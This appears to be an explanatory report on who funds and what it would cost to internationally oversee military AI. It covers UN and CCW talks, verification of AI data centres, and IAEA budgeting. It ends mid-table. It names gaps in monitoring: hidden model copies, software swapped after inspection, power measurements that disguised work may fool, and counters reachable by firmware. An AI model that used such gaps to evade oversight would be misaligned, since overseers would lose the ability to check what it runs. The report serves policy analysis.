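# Who pays for international oversight of military AI: verification, monitoring and capacity-building

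## What is there to pay for, and who pays now?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, including weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, software that suggests targets or courses of action to commanders, and routine applications such as logistics. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, and since about 2023 they have also discussed military AI more broadly. International oversight would mean having outsiders check what armed forces do with the technology and helping countries that lack the experts to manage it themselves. As of December 2026, no international inspectorate for military AI exists, and states pay for meetings and reports.

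### Verification, monitoring and capacity-building

Verification means checking, by inspection or technical means, whether a state keeps its commitments. It could, for example, be applied to nuclear command. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Verifying such a commitment would mean finding out whether a launch order really depends on a person's decision and not on software alone. No treaty obliges the nuclear powers to allow this. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine opponents, and all six have nuclear weapons (Israel has never confirmed its own). The United States, the United Kingdom and France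 had already stated in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Neither statement is legally binding, and neither provides for inspection.

Monitoring is the continuous collection of information about an activity, whether or not any commitment covers it, so it can start before any commitment is made. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German technology site heise, wrote that one modest hope at a summit in February 2026 was a shared database of incidents involving military AI systems. The database would not need a treaty, but it would need staff every year to gather reports and decide which to believe.

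Capacity-building is help that gives a state the skills, institutions or equipment to take part in an arrangement or comply with it, such as training government lawyers and engineers to review an AI-enabled weapon before the army buys it. There is some evidence that states need this help. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on military AI, only 31 states replied, whereas 73 had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) take the gap as a sign that states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. The gap is a rough indicator, since a government may also stay silent because it has little interest in the subject or prefers not to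 reveal its position.

### Where an international body gets its money

States that join an organisation or treaty may have to pay an assessed contribution, which is a percentage of the budget set by a table called the scale of assessments. A member owes its full share even if it voted against some of the activities being funded. This is the most protective kind of income for an inspectorate, because no single government can decide what gets inspected by choosing what to fund. However, members approve the budget together, so those who dislike inspection can fight to keep it small. And if a large contributor falls into arrears, meaning that its dues are overdue, the staff cannot make up the shortfall.

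Voluntary contributions are money that a government, company or foundation chooses to give and can stop giving. Donors often earmark them, or restrict them to a named purpose, and an institution may hold them in a trust fund separate from its main budget. New activities often begin this way because one willing government is enough to start a project. Voluntary funding suits inspection less well, because a body that hopes for a grant from a government next year has a reason to be lenient with that government, and a donor that dislikes a finding can stop giving without breaking any rule.

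A few organisations also earn their own income. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets most of its income from fees on international patent and trademark applications, so it depends on its customers, and much less than other UN agencies on what governments choose to pay. This does little harm with patents, but a military AI body that relied on fees from arms manufacturers for certifying their products would have to worry about losing their business.

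A UN General Assembly resolution does not itself provide funding. If a draft would require new spending, the Secretariat estimates the cost, and the Assembly's budget committee considers whether to add it to the regular budget, which member states fund through assessed contributions. If no new money follows, officials have to fit the work into their existing budgets or find donors. The budget is a fair guide to how serious states were about a resolution.

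### What states have agreed to so far

The General Assembly took up military AI as a separate subject in 2024, with a resolution that South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft called on states to help developing countries "on a voluntary basis" by exchanging good practices and lessons learned. Capacity-building was therefore included from the start, but it was voluntary and had no budget.

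The same resolution led to the Secretary-General's request for views and to a report in June 2025. In that report, states named eleven priorities for future talks, which Bruun and colleagues set out in full. The priorities include capacity-building, international cooperation and assistance, and transparency and confidence-building measures, but not verification.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second Korean-Dutch text, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia had voted no in committee the year before; now the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them. Despite the large majority, the resolution created little new activity. The operative paragraphs published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) provide for a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026, open to states, international organisations, companies, academics and civil-society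 organisations, and for a written factual summary for the First Committee.

That meeting took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend, Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, written for the magazine of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia's representative opposed anything binding. Most participants agreed that more consultations would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June exchanges could lead to a single permanent forum on the subject, though they expect the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

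South Korea and the Netherlands introduced a third resolution in autumn 2026. Korea.net, the South Korean government's website, reported in early November that the UN had adopted it (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, 2026). The timing suggests that this was a vote in the First Committee, with the full Assembly still to vote. The previous year's committee vote was on 6 November, more than three weeks before the Assembly's, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Korea.net tags its article "structured dialogue". If the resolution sets up such a dialogue, the earlier three days of talks will be followed by further discussion.

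Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 80 states represented, 35 endorsed the final document, *Pathways to Action*. Ermert noted that neither the United States nor China was among them. *Pathways to Action* asks national governments for testing before deployment, legal reviews, audit trails and operator training. All measures between governments are voluntary, and the closest to inspection is an invitation to explore visits to one another's facilities, "where feasible and consistent with national security". The document also encourages regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs for developing countries, but does not specify who would finance them.

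The talks with the best chance of producing a treaty cover only autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon and that 128 countries have ratified. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument. The formal meetings came to 30 days, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026, according to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks. The group's working draft has five parts: what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how international humanitarian law applies, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance with that law, and accountability. Verification has no part of its own, although an inspection clause could in principle go under compliance.

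In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group in the field (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The International Committee of the Red Cross read the vote as a call to negotiate an instrument. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed opening negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November.

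The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) linked this result to the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any one country block a text. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". There are some grounds for optimism, since the new mandate, as the Turkish news site Anews reported, lets the experts recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol.

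The choice of legal instrument also affects funding. A treaty can oblige its members to pay for a secretariat or inspectors, but a political declaration normally creates no dues, so any work that follows from it depends on voluntary contributions or an existing budget. Until the experts settle what kind of instrument they are writing, nobody can say how a future oversight body would be funded.

### Whose budget pays for what

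Two newer UN bodies deal with AI, but their mandates cover only non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who report on the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil-society organisations, which the General Assembly designed as a forum for discussion with no power to negotiate. Bruun and colleagues describe a clear separation inside the UN between military and non-military AI, so neither body can take on military oversight unless the Assembly changes its mandate.

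The Dialogue and the Panel are still useful examples of how cheaply the UN funds new AI institutions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a 2026 brief by Camelli and de Mooij from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Dialogue received no new money from the regular budget and must rely on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations. This finding covers only the Dialogue, but the Panel is probably financed in a similar way, since the Assembly created both in the same resolution, 79/325.

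| Activity | What the money buys | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Assembly work on military AI | The 2025 report, the three-day exchange of June 2026, a written summary | Mainly the UN regular budget, from assessed contributions |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Ten days of expert meetings a year in 2024–2026, review conferences | States taking part in the CCW, through assessed shares separate from the UN regular budget |
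| REAIM summits | A summit and a non-binding document | No common budget; host governments and participants |
| Global Dialogue (civilian AI only) | A two-day meeting each year | Voluntary contributions and existing organisations |
| Scientific Panel (civilian AI only) | Expert reports | Probably the same mix as the Dialogue |
| Inspection of military AI | Nothing yet | Nobody |

Some of these entries are inferred from how the institutions work, since the resolutions and summit texts rarely specify who pays. The Assembly told UNODA to provide "the support necessary" for the June exchanges. UNODA is part of the UN Secretariat, and the regular budget covers the Secretariat's core costs, though disarmament officials also raise money from donors. REAIM has no members to collect dues from, leaving the host to put on the event and delegations to pay their own way.

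The United States has the largest assessed share of the UN regular budget, so it owes part of the cost of a meeting that it voted against and then did not attend. Under assessed funding, states that are outvoted are supposed to pay too, but they may not do so. Even the CCW, whose meetings cost little by the standards of arms control, has members that are behind with their dues.

Most of the money for studies and for help to poorer states is voluntary. Norway supported Camelli and de Mooij's brief. A Dutch initiative produced the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body whose 2025 report set out guidance for governments, armed forces and industry. On the civilian side, Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries. Governments that already favour rules for military AI thus pay for much of the thinking about them, and they need no one's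 permission to do so. Inspecting another country's military sites, however, requires that country's consent, no matter how much a donor is willing to give.

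## How much would international oversight of military AI cost?

Nobody seems to have published a budget for inspecting military AI. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) comes closest, estimating that an international body for AI in general would cost between $5 million and $10 billion a year, depending on what it does. An inspectorate that visited a few dozen declared data centres might cost between $11 million and $149 million a year, though several of the inputs to that estimate are guesses. Such an inspectorate could not inspect the weapons themselves, even with a larger budget.

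### What comparable organisations spend

Curl collected the recent annual budgets of 20 international organisations and sorted them into six groups by function. Curl then used each group's spending as a guide to the cost of an AI body with the same function. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science, has a budget of $10 million a year, while member states spend $3 billion a year on the International Space Station.

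| Function | Curl's range per year | Possible military counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific consensus-building | $5–50 million | Expert reports on military AI |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | A permanent forum for governments |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | An inspectorate |
| Systemic risk management and crisis response | $100 million–1 billion | Help during incidents that involve military AI |
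| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Shared laboratories |
| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Access to models and equipment for poorer states |

These ranges are rough because an organisation's budget records what its members agreed to pay, which may be more or less than the work requires. Curl was also writing about civilian AI. The best-known body in the enforcement group is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Curl doubts that the comparison holds even for civilian AI, because few countries build nuclear weapons but many companies and governments develop AI. Regulators could limit oversight to the most capable models, which only about 40 companies develop.

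Military AI is harder to narrow down. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 systems from nine countries, 14 of them already deployed. The systems range from a Ukrainian quadcopter to American command software.

Curl expects political opposition to stop an enforcement body before a lack of funding does. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply of AI hardware, and Curl asks why such countries would defer to an international agency when they and a few allies can set standards and write export controls themselves. Armed forces also have a reason to refuse inspections, because an inspector might learn how their weapons work. No newer survey seems to have replaced Curl's, and recent technical papers mostly discuss whether verification would work and how long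 the tools would take to build.

### What verification would have to buy

Most of this research concerns large data centres, where companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips. It applies to military AI to the extent that armed forces use similar data centres, and is much less useful for overseeing drones.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that physical inspections could begin immediately if states granted access. The vast majority of the other methods they reviewed need years of research first. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors would count chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras.

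In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all of the world's millions of AI chips frequently. They would have inspectors check a data centre thoroughly once, check it again after maintenance or when another state demanded it, and make random visits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests visiting only the largest clusters and opening only randomly chosen racks.

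An agreement between two countries might not need paid international staff. Uppsala University (2026) described a dataset of treaties in which 95% of bilateral treaties with inspections used the parties' own inspectors. The United States and China would therefore probably pay for a deal between them from their own national budgets.

Between visits, equipment would have to monitor the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes network taps that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Its summary lists the engineering problems but gives no prices. The nearest published figure comes from nuclear inspection. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of neutrino detectors, put the IAEA's spending on equipment at roughly $100,000 per reactor site over five years.

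Chipmakers could also build the meter into the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews one design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a processor. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The silicon is cheap, but leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such meters, and chips that carry them would take about 4 more years to spread. Adapting the performance counters that chips already contain would cost least, but Ansari considers that the weakest option against a determined cheat, because engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

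Analysing the data without exposing secrets needs a building as well as software. Harack and colleagues outline one procedure:

1. A device on the network computes a short string from the data that pass through it. The string identifies the data without revealing them.
2. The inspected state hands over the strings and keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick a sample, and the state loads the matching data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
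4. Software there confirms that the data fit the strings and tests whether the work obeyed the rules. Only the result leaves the building.

The components are mature, but Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing them at scale remain open questions.

Inspected states would also have to pay to escort visitors, prepare sites and cover up unrelated equipment, and they might have to accept slower computing. The only roughly comparable figure is Curl's assumption that auditing an AI company costs about $200,000, and a military site would probably need more preparation than an office.

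| Cost item | Published figure | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing tools | Grant sizes for related research | The cost of a complete set of working tools |
| Equipment at data centres | About $100,000 per nuclear reactor site over five years | Any price for AI equipment |
| Inspectors | Numbers of nuclear inspections | Staffing and pay for AI inspections |
| Analysis | None | Staff and computing needs |
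| Protecting secrets | None | The cost of a neutral data centre |
| States' own compliance | About $200,000 per audit of an AI company | Any figure for a military site |

### Who pays to develop the tools

Little public information is available on what international oversight of military AI would cost. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes equipment tests by two small companies, one of them Amodo itself. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips that taps the network traffic and repeats some of the computing to check whether it matches what the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team of attackers tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo does not name the government or give a budget for either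 project. It also has an interest in more funding for the field.

The British government funds related work through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *funding opportunities* include £200,000 to £2 million each for four to six teams to build open-source tools, and £100,000 to £3 million each for teams doing more basic research. The programme aims to let AI agents negotiate and deal with one another securely, so only part of it would help a treaty inspector.

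Others have proposed funders but have not secured any money. Baker and colleagues suggest national AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, wants the American government to prepare verification measures in its AI dialogue with China and national AI institutes to build the technical skills. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, assigns the research to the treaty's own technical body, so its members would pay. That money would arrive only after governments sign, and they may want to see working tools first.

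*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, found that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

### Why military AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors track a physical substance that is difficult to produce, whereas an AI model is a file that a state can copy. A state can also load different software into a weapon after the inspector has gone home, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. In a data centre, the remedy is continued monitoring, which adds to the cost of equipment and analysis. For weapons, the remedies are speculative. One is to lock a model to a single device so that neither works without the other, but the army could then no longer update its own software.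 Inspectors also cannot prove that a state has no other copy of a model hidden somewhere, however much they spend.

Civilian and military AI also run on the same chips. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the gap between civilian and military uses as unusually small, and a company's data centre could train a targeting model as easily as a translation model. Inspectors would have to cover civilian sites too or accept that military work might move there. Because this is mainly a problem of scale, more funding would help.

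Remote measurements could replace some visits, but they are not yet dependable. Ansari notes that power use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Software that also looks at network and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The finite supply of chips helps inspectors, because the more chips a state can account for, the less computing power it has left for secret work.

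Secrecy is manageable in data centres because a walk through one reveals the layout, machines and cables, which is more or less what inspectors need to see. Armed forces may still want to hide where their computers are. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres in shipping containers, which a state could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. MIRI's draft treaty would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Both ideas would make inspection more acceptable and probably more expensive.

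To show that the software in a drone cannot fire without a human command, a state would have to reveal the hardware design in detail, probably for every drone of that type. Inspectors would also learn a good deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. Even then, an automated system elsewhere could send the firing signal. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept such inspections. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. By contrast, they rate rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years.

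Copying and shared hardware mostly make the inspection of data centres more expensive. For weapons, frequent software updates and military secrecy rule out reliable verification for now, whatever the budget. Promises to keep humans in control face the same obstacle. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work.

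Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a cheaper option, in which governments agree on shared testing standards and then test their weapons with their own personnel, without disclosing sensitive details. Defence ministries would pay most of the cost, and the international part would be little more than a standing forum with some technical staff. The forum could also coordinate audits. But because each government would run its own tests, its rivals would have to take much of the result on trust.

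### An estimate for a small inspectorate

Suppose some states agree to declare the data centres where their armed forces train or run AI models, and to let an international team inspect these centres, but not weapons. In the low-cost case, the team uses methods that exist today: it counts chips, looks for tampering and installs cameras. In the high-cost case, it also uses network taps and a small neutral data centre to check what the chips have been computing.

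| Assumption | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | 20 | 60 |
| Visits to each per year | 2 | 4 |
| Inspectors per visit | 3 | 4 |
| Working days per inspector per visit, with preparation and report | 10 | 10 |
| Working days per inspector per year | 200 | 200 |
| Other staff (analysts, engineers, security, administration) | 20 | 100 |
| Cost per employee per year, including office space | $200,000 | $300,000 |
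| Travel per inspector per visit | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Equipment per site over five years | $100,000 | $2 million |

The low case has 40 visits a year, each requiring three inspectors for ten days. That comes to 1,200 working days, or six full-time inspectors. The high case has 240 visits and 9,600 working days, or 48 full-time inspectors. Both are small operations by nuclear standards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports about 2,900 IAEA inspections a year in 2019 and 2020.

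| Annual cost, in millions of dollars | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 5.2 | 44.4 |
| Travel | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Equipment | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Secure analysis | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Developing tools | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Contingency, 20% | 1.8 | 24.8 |
| **Total** | **11.0** | **148.8** |

Some of these inputs are based on comparable spending elsewhere. The low equipment figure is what the IAEA spends at a reactor, and the high figure is twenty times that. The high figure for secure analysis, $30 million, is what the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, spends on computing each year, according to Curl. The tool development figures are based on ARIA's grants for open-source tools, which total £0.8 million to £12 million, or about $1 million to $16 million at Curl's exchange rate. The estimate assumes that the inspectorate spends that much every year. The other inputs, including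 pay, travel, the number of visits and the low figure of $2 million for secure analysis, are assumptions.

The two totals differ partly because prices are uncertain and partly because the two teams would find out different things. For $11 million, states would learn whether the declared chips were still in place and untouched, but very little about what the chips were doing. The high case would try to answer that question with equipment still under development, so no state could buy the full version today. Equipment, secure analysis and tool development make up 56% of its cost before the contingency, and these items have the weakest evidence.

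The low total is well below Curl's range of $50–500 million for standards enforcement, as expected for a body with 26 employees and one task. The high total falls within that range and is close to the £100 million (about $132 million) that Curl gives as the budget of the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, so a group of rich countries could afford it.

The budget depends heavily on the number of sites. In the high case, each additional data centre adds just under $1 million a year for inspectors, travel, equipment and contingency. If the agreement had to include civilian data centres and the total rose from 60 to 600, the budget would reach about $670 million even with no extra support staff. That many sites is plausible, since *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, although fewer would have held advanced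 AI chips at the time.

These totals exclude what the inspected states would spend. If each visit cost the host about $200,000, as much as Curl's company audit, the hosts would together pay another $8 million a year in the low case and $48 million in the high case.

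## How are nuclear inspections paid for?

All 180 members of the IAEA pay part of the cost of nuclear inspections, whether or not they have a reactor. In 2026 the agency is charging them €172.4 million for safeguards, its checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. That is more than the high estimate above for inspecting military data centres. Members' contributions have funded routine inspections for decades, but this arrangement adapts slowly, so the agency had to ask for donations when governments suddenly wanted much closer monitoring of Iran.

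### Working out each member's bill

The calculation for 2026 appears in the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), a proposal to the General Conference, where all members vote. It has four steps:

1. The agency splits the total of about €439.0 million into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else, including nuclear safety, research and administration.
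2. It looks up each member's percentage in the UN scale of assessments, which reflects national income, with adjustments for debt and population.
3. It raises the top contributor, the United States, from 22% to 25%. It leaves the 21 members on the UN's minimum rate at 0.001% and multiplies everyone else's percentage by a coefficient of 0.96196. The results are the members' base rates, and they add up to exactly 100%.
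4. It applies the base rates to both parts of the budget. Some poor members get a discount on the safeguards part, and a group of richer members covers the difference.

The coefficient comes from dividing what the other members must pay at the IAEA by what they pay at the UN:

(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 ≈ 0.96196

Here 99.965 is the IAEA members' combined percentage of the UN scale, and 0.021 is the total for the 21 smallest payers. The other members get almost 4% off their UN rates because the United States pays more than its UN rate of 22%. The agency describes the coefficient as compensation for differences in membership between the two organisations, but these differences have little effect on it. If the United States stayed at 22%, the coefficient would be about 1.0004.

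A state assessed at 1% on the UN scale has a base rate of 0.962%. Its bill depends on whether it pays the full rate for safeguards or 88% of it, the only discounted rate still in use.

| Part of the bill | Charged 88% for safeguards | Charged the full rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except safeguards | €2.56 million | €2.56 million |
| Safeguards | €1.46 million | €1.66 million |
| **Total** | **€4.02 million** | **€4.22 million** |

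At its base rate, the United States owes about €110 million, including €43 million for safeguards. A member on the minimum rate owes about €4,400, including roughly €1,700 for safeguards. These figures use the agency's budget rate of one dollar to one euro. But the agency bills members partly in dollars and partly in euros, so the value of their bills changes with the exchange rate.

The scale for 2027 does not seem to be public yet. The General Conference would normally have adopted it in September 2026. It adopted the 2025 scale on 19 September 2024, according to the IAEA's *Scale of assessment of Member States' contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2024). Little should change from 2026, because the UN General Assembly fixed one UN scale for 2025 to 2027 and the IAEA's preliminary total for 2027 is the same as for 2026.

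### The discount for poorer members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and obliged all its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The IAEA's costs rose, and most of the countries it now had to inspect were poor. Mayhew and Kirsten, in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, explain that the agency's members agreed in 1971 to give these countries partial relief from safeguards costs. This later became known as shielding. The unshielded members paid more than their normal share to fill the gap.

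The agency began to phase out shielding in 2006. It sorted the shielded members by income per head and gave the richest group 7 years to reach the full rate, the next two groups 12 and 17 years, and the least developed countries 25 years. The 12-year period ended in 2019 and the 17-year period in 2024, so only the least developed countries still have a discount. By the same count, their 25-year period should end in 2032.

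The 2026 scale still uses the old labels, which makes shielding look more common than it is. It lists 122 members as shielded, although most of them now pay the full rate. Another 26, mainly countries that joined after the phase-out began, pay the base rate, and 32 unshielded members cover the shortfall, which is now very small. The UN caps the rate of a least developed country at 0.01%, according to a paper by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. A country at the cap saves about €2,000 a year. The IAEA plans national projects in 37 least developed countries, and if all of them had the maximum discount, the 32 unshielded members would have to cover only about €74,000 between them. No country that still has the discount is anywhere near 1% of the UN scale, so the left-hand column of the table above is hypothetical.

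Shielding cost more when it covered larger developing countries. The United States paid 25.3% of the regular budget in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). The 0.3 percentage points above its base rate, worth about $1 million, were probably its share of the amount that shielded countries did not pay.

Shielding is a fairly encouraging precedent for an AI treaty. Rich members accepted a surcharge so that poor ones would support inspection, and it was small enough to last. But the discount that members agreed to in 1971 will have taken about 60 years to disappear, so negotiators who want a temporary discount should write an end date into the treaty.

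### Why the budget does not grow

Zero real growth means that a budget rises only in line with prices, while zero nominal growth means that it stays at the same number of euros and buys less as prices rise. The IAEA's members have pushed for zero real growth since the 1980s, and the current budget is tighter still. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) records that officials proposed a price adjustment of 3.8% in each year and that members agreed to none. This costs the agency €51.0 million over the two years, with about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, when it will go without both years' adjustments.

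Much of the pressure has come from the Geneva Group, an alliance of the main Western contributors. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, describe its history in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times. They write that the group's members have consulted since the 1960s on holding down the cost of international organisations. In the 1980s the group began to impose zero real budget growth across the UN system, and it later moved to zero nominal growth, regardless of what each organisation had to do.

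Carlson and Tilemann think this is too blunt. Contributors could answer that officials look for savings only when money is short. The IAEA did find €4.4 million in savings for 2026–2027, but that is less than a tenth of what it lost from the missing price adjustments.

IAEA members have occasionally approved larger budget increases than usual. After the inflation of 2022, the agency calculated that it needed 11.6% more for 2023 to keep up with rising costs. A special session of the General Conference approved 6.6%, which was a large increase by the agency's standards but still a cut in real terms.

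Formally, the large contributors cannot impose any of this. The budget needs a two-thirds majority in both the General Conference and the Board of Governors, the agency's 35-member executive body, so the developing countries could in principle vote for more. But they would then depend on the outvoted states to pay, and late payment by the United States and China has already left the agency short of cash. In May 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warned that repeated zero nominal growth meant real cuts and would eventually damage the agency's work. The EU still supported the draft budget for 2027 for the sake of consensus.

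Developing countries also make it hard to raise the safeguards budget alone. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the main dispute in budget talks is usually over the balance between promoting nuclear technology, including help for poorer members, and safety and inspection. The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries, insisted in May that peaceful uses, safety and safeguards are equally important and that the budget should reflect this. Safeguards made up 38% of the agency's operating budget in 2014 and 39% in 2026. Over those years the agency took on the Iran agreement and many new facilities, so the stable share probably reflects budget politics more than the amount of inspection work.

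### What donors pay for

The agency fills part of the gap with voluntary contributions outside its regular budget, which it calls extrabudgetary funding. Donors have paid for laboratories, nuclear security and a reserve of reactor fuel, which a private organisation helped to finance. The IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) lists €423.3 million in assessed contributions from members in 2024 and €258.6 million in voluntary contributions of all kinds. The voluntary total fell by 5.1% in 2025, when it made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue.

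The 2026 budget lists €187.6 million of work as "unfunded", meaning that the agency needs donors to pay for it. Safeguards account for €51.3 million of this, or about €3 for every €10 they receive in assessed money, and most of the rest is for other departments. Nuclear security, which covers protection against theft and sabotage, has €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43.0 million from donors.

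An activity that starts on donations can remain dependent on them, as nuclear security has. Before the agency set up its Nuclear Security Fund in 2002, members considered four options, two of them with mandatory payments, and chose a purely voluntary fund. Some expected mandatory payments to replace it eventually, but members have never agreed to that, and about 85% of the nuclear security budget for 2026 still depends on donors.

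Mayhew and Kirsten state that the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must pay for safeguards inspections, while donors may support training and research. According to a summary of a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report in the trade newsletter WTTL, the IAEA also has a policy against using donations for inspectors' salaries. These restrictions make it harder for a government to buy leniency or pay for extra inspections of a rival. They also prevent the IAEA from hiring more inspectors when its regular budget does not grow, even if a donor offers the money.

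Donors pay for work that supports inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) counted 23 countries, plus the European Commission, with programmes that give the IAEA's safeguards department cash, equipment or experts. In 2022 the United States paid $105 million towards the IAEA's regular budget and gave $31 million through its support programme. It also spent more than $103 million at home on work that helps safeguards indirectly, including research at national laboratories. Much of the technology that inspectors may one day use is therefore funded from one member's domestic budget, and other members have no say in how that money is spent.

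Carlson and Tilemann warn that donors may gain too much influence over the agency's priorities. The Group of 77 shares this worry and also wants to prevent fundraising for other projects from drawing money away from technical help. None of these sources gives an example of a donor changing an inspection finding. The salary rule may be working, or influence may be hard to see from outside.

### Paying to monitor Iran

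In November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on an interim deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, and they asked the IAEA to check that Iran complied. The agency already inspected Iran under its ordinary safeguards agreement, but it now had to nearly double the staff working on Iran, visit more often and install more equipment. The request came in the middle of a budget cycle, and the regular budget had no money for the extra work.

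In January 2014 the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* put the extra cost of monitoring at about €6 million for six months. The safeguards department could cover €0.5 million by rescheduling other work, and member states would have to donate the remaining €5.5 million. The director general, Yukiya Amano, asked the board to approve the monitoring "subject to the availability of funds".

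Donations covered the monitoring of the interim nuclear deal with Iran, but with little to spare. In August 2015, a month after negotiators concluded the full agreement, the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* reported that monitoring the interim deal was costing €800,000 a month and that donations would run out by the end of September. Monitoring the full agreement would cost €9.2 million a year. Of this, €3.0 million was for the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites, and €6.2 million was for checking Iran's other commitments.

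| Period | Estimated extra cost | Voluntary money |
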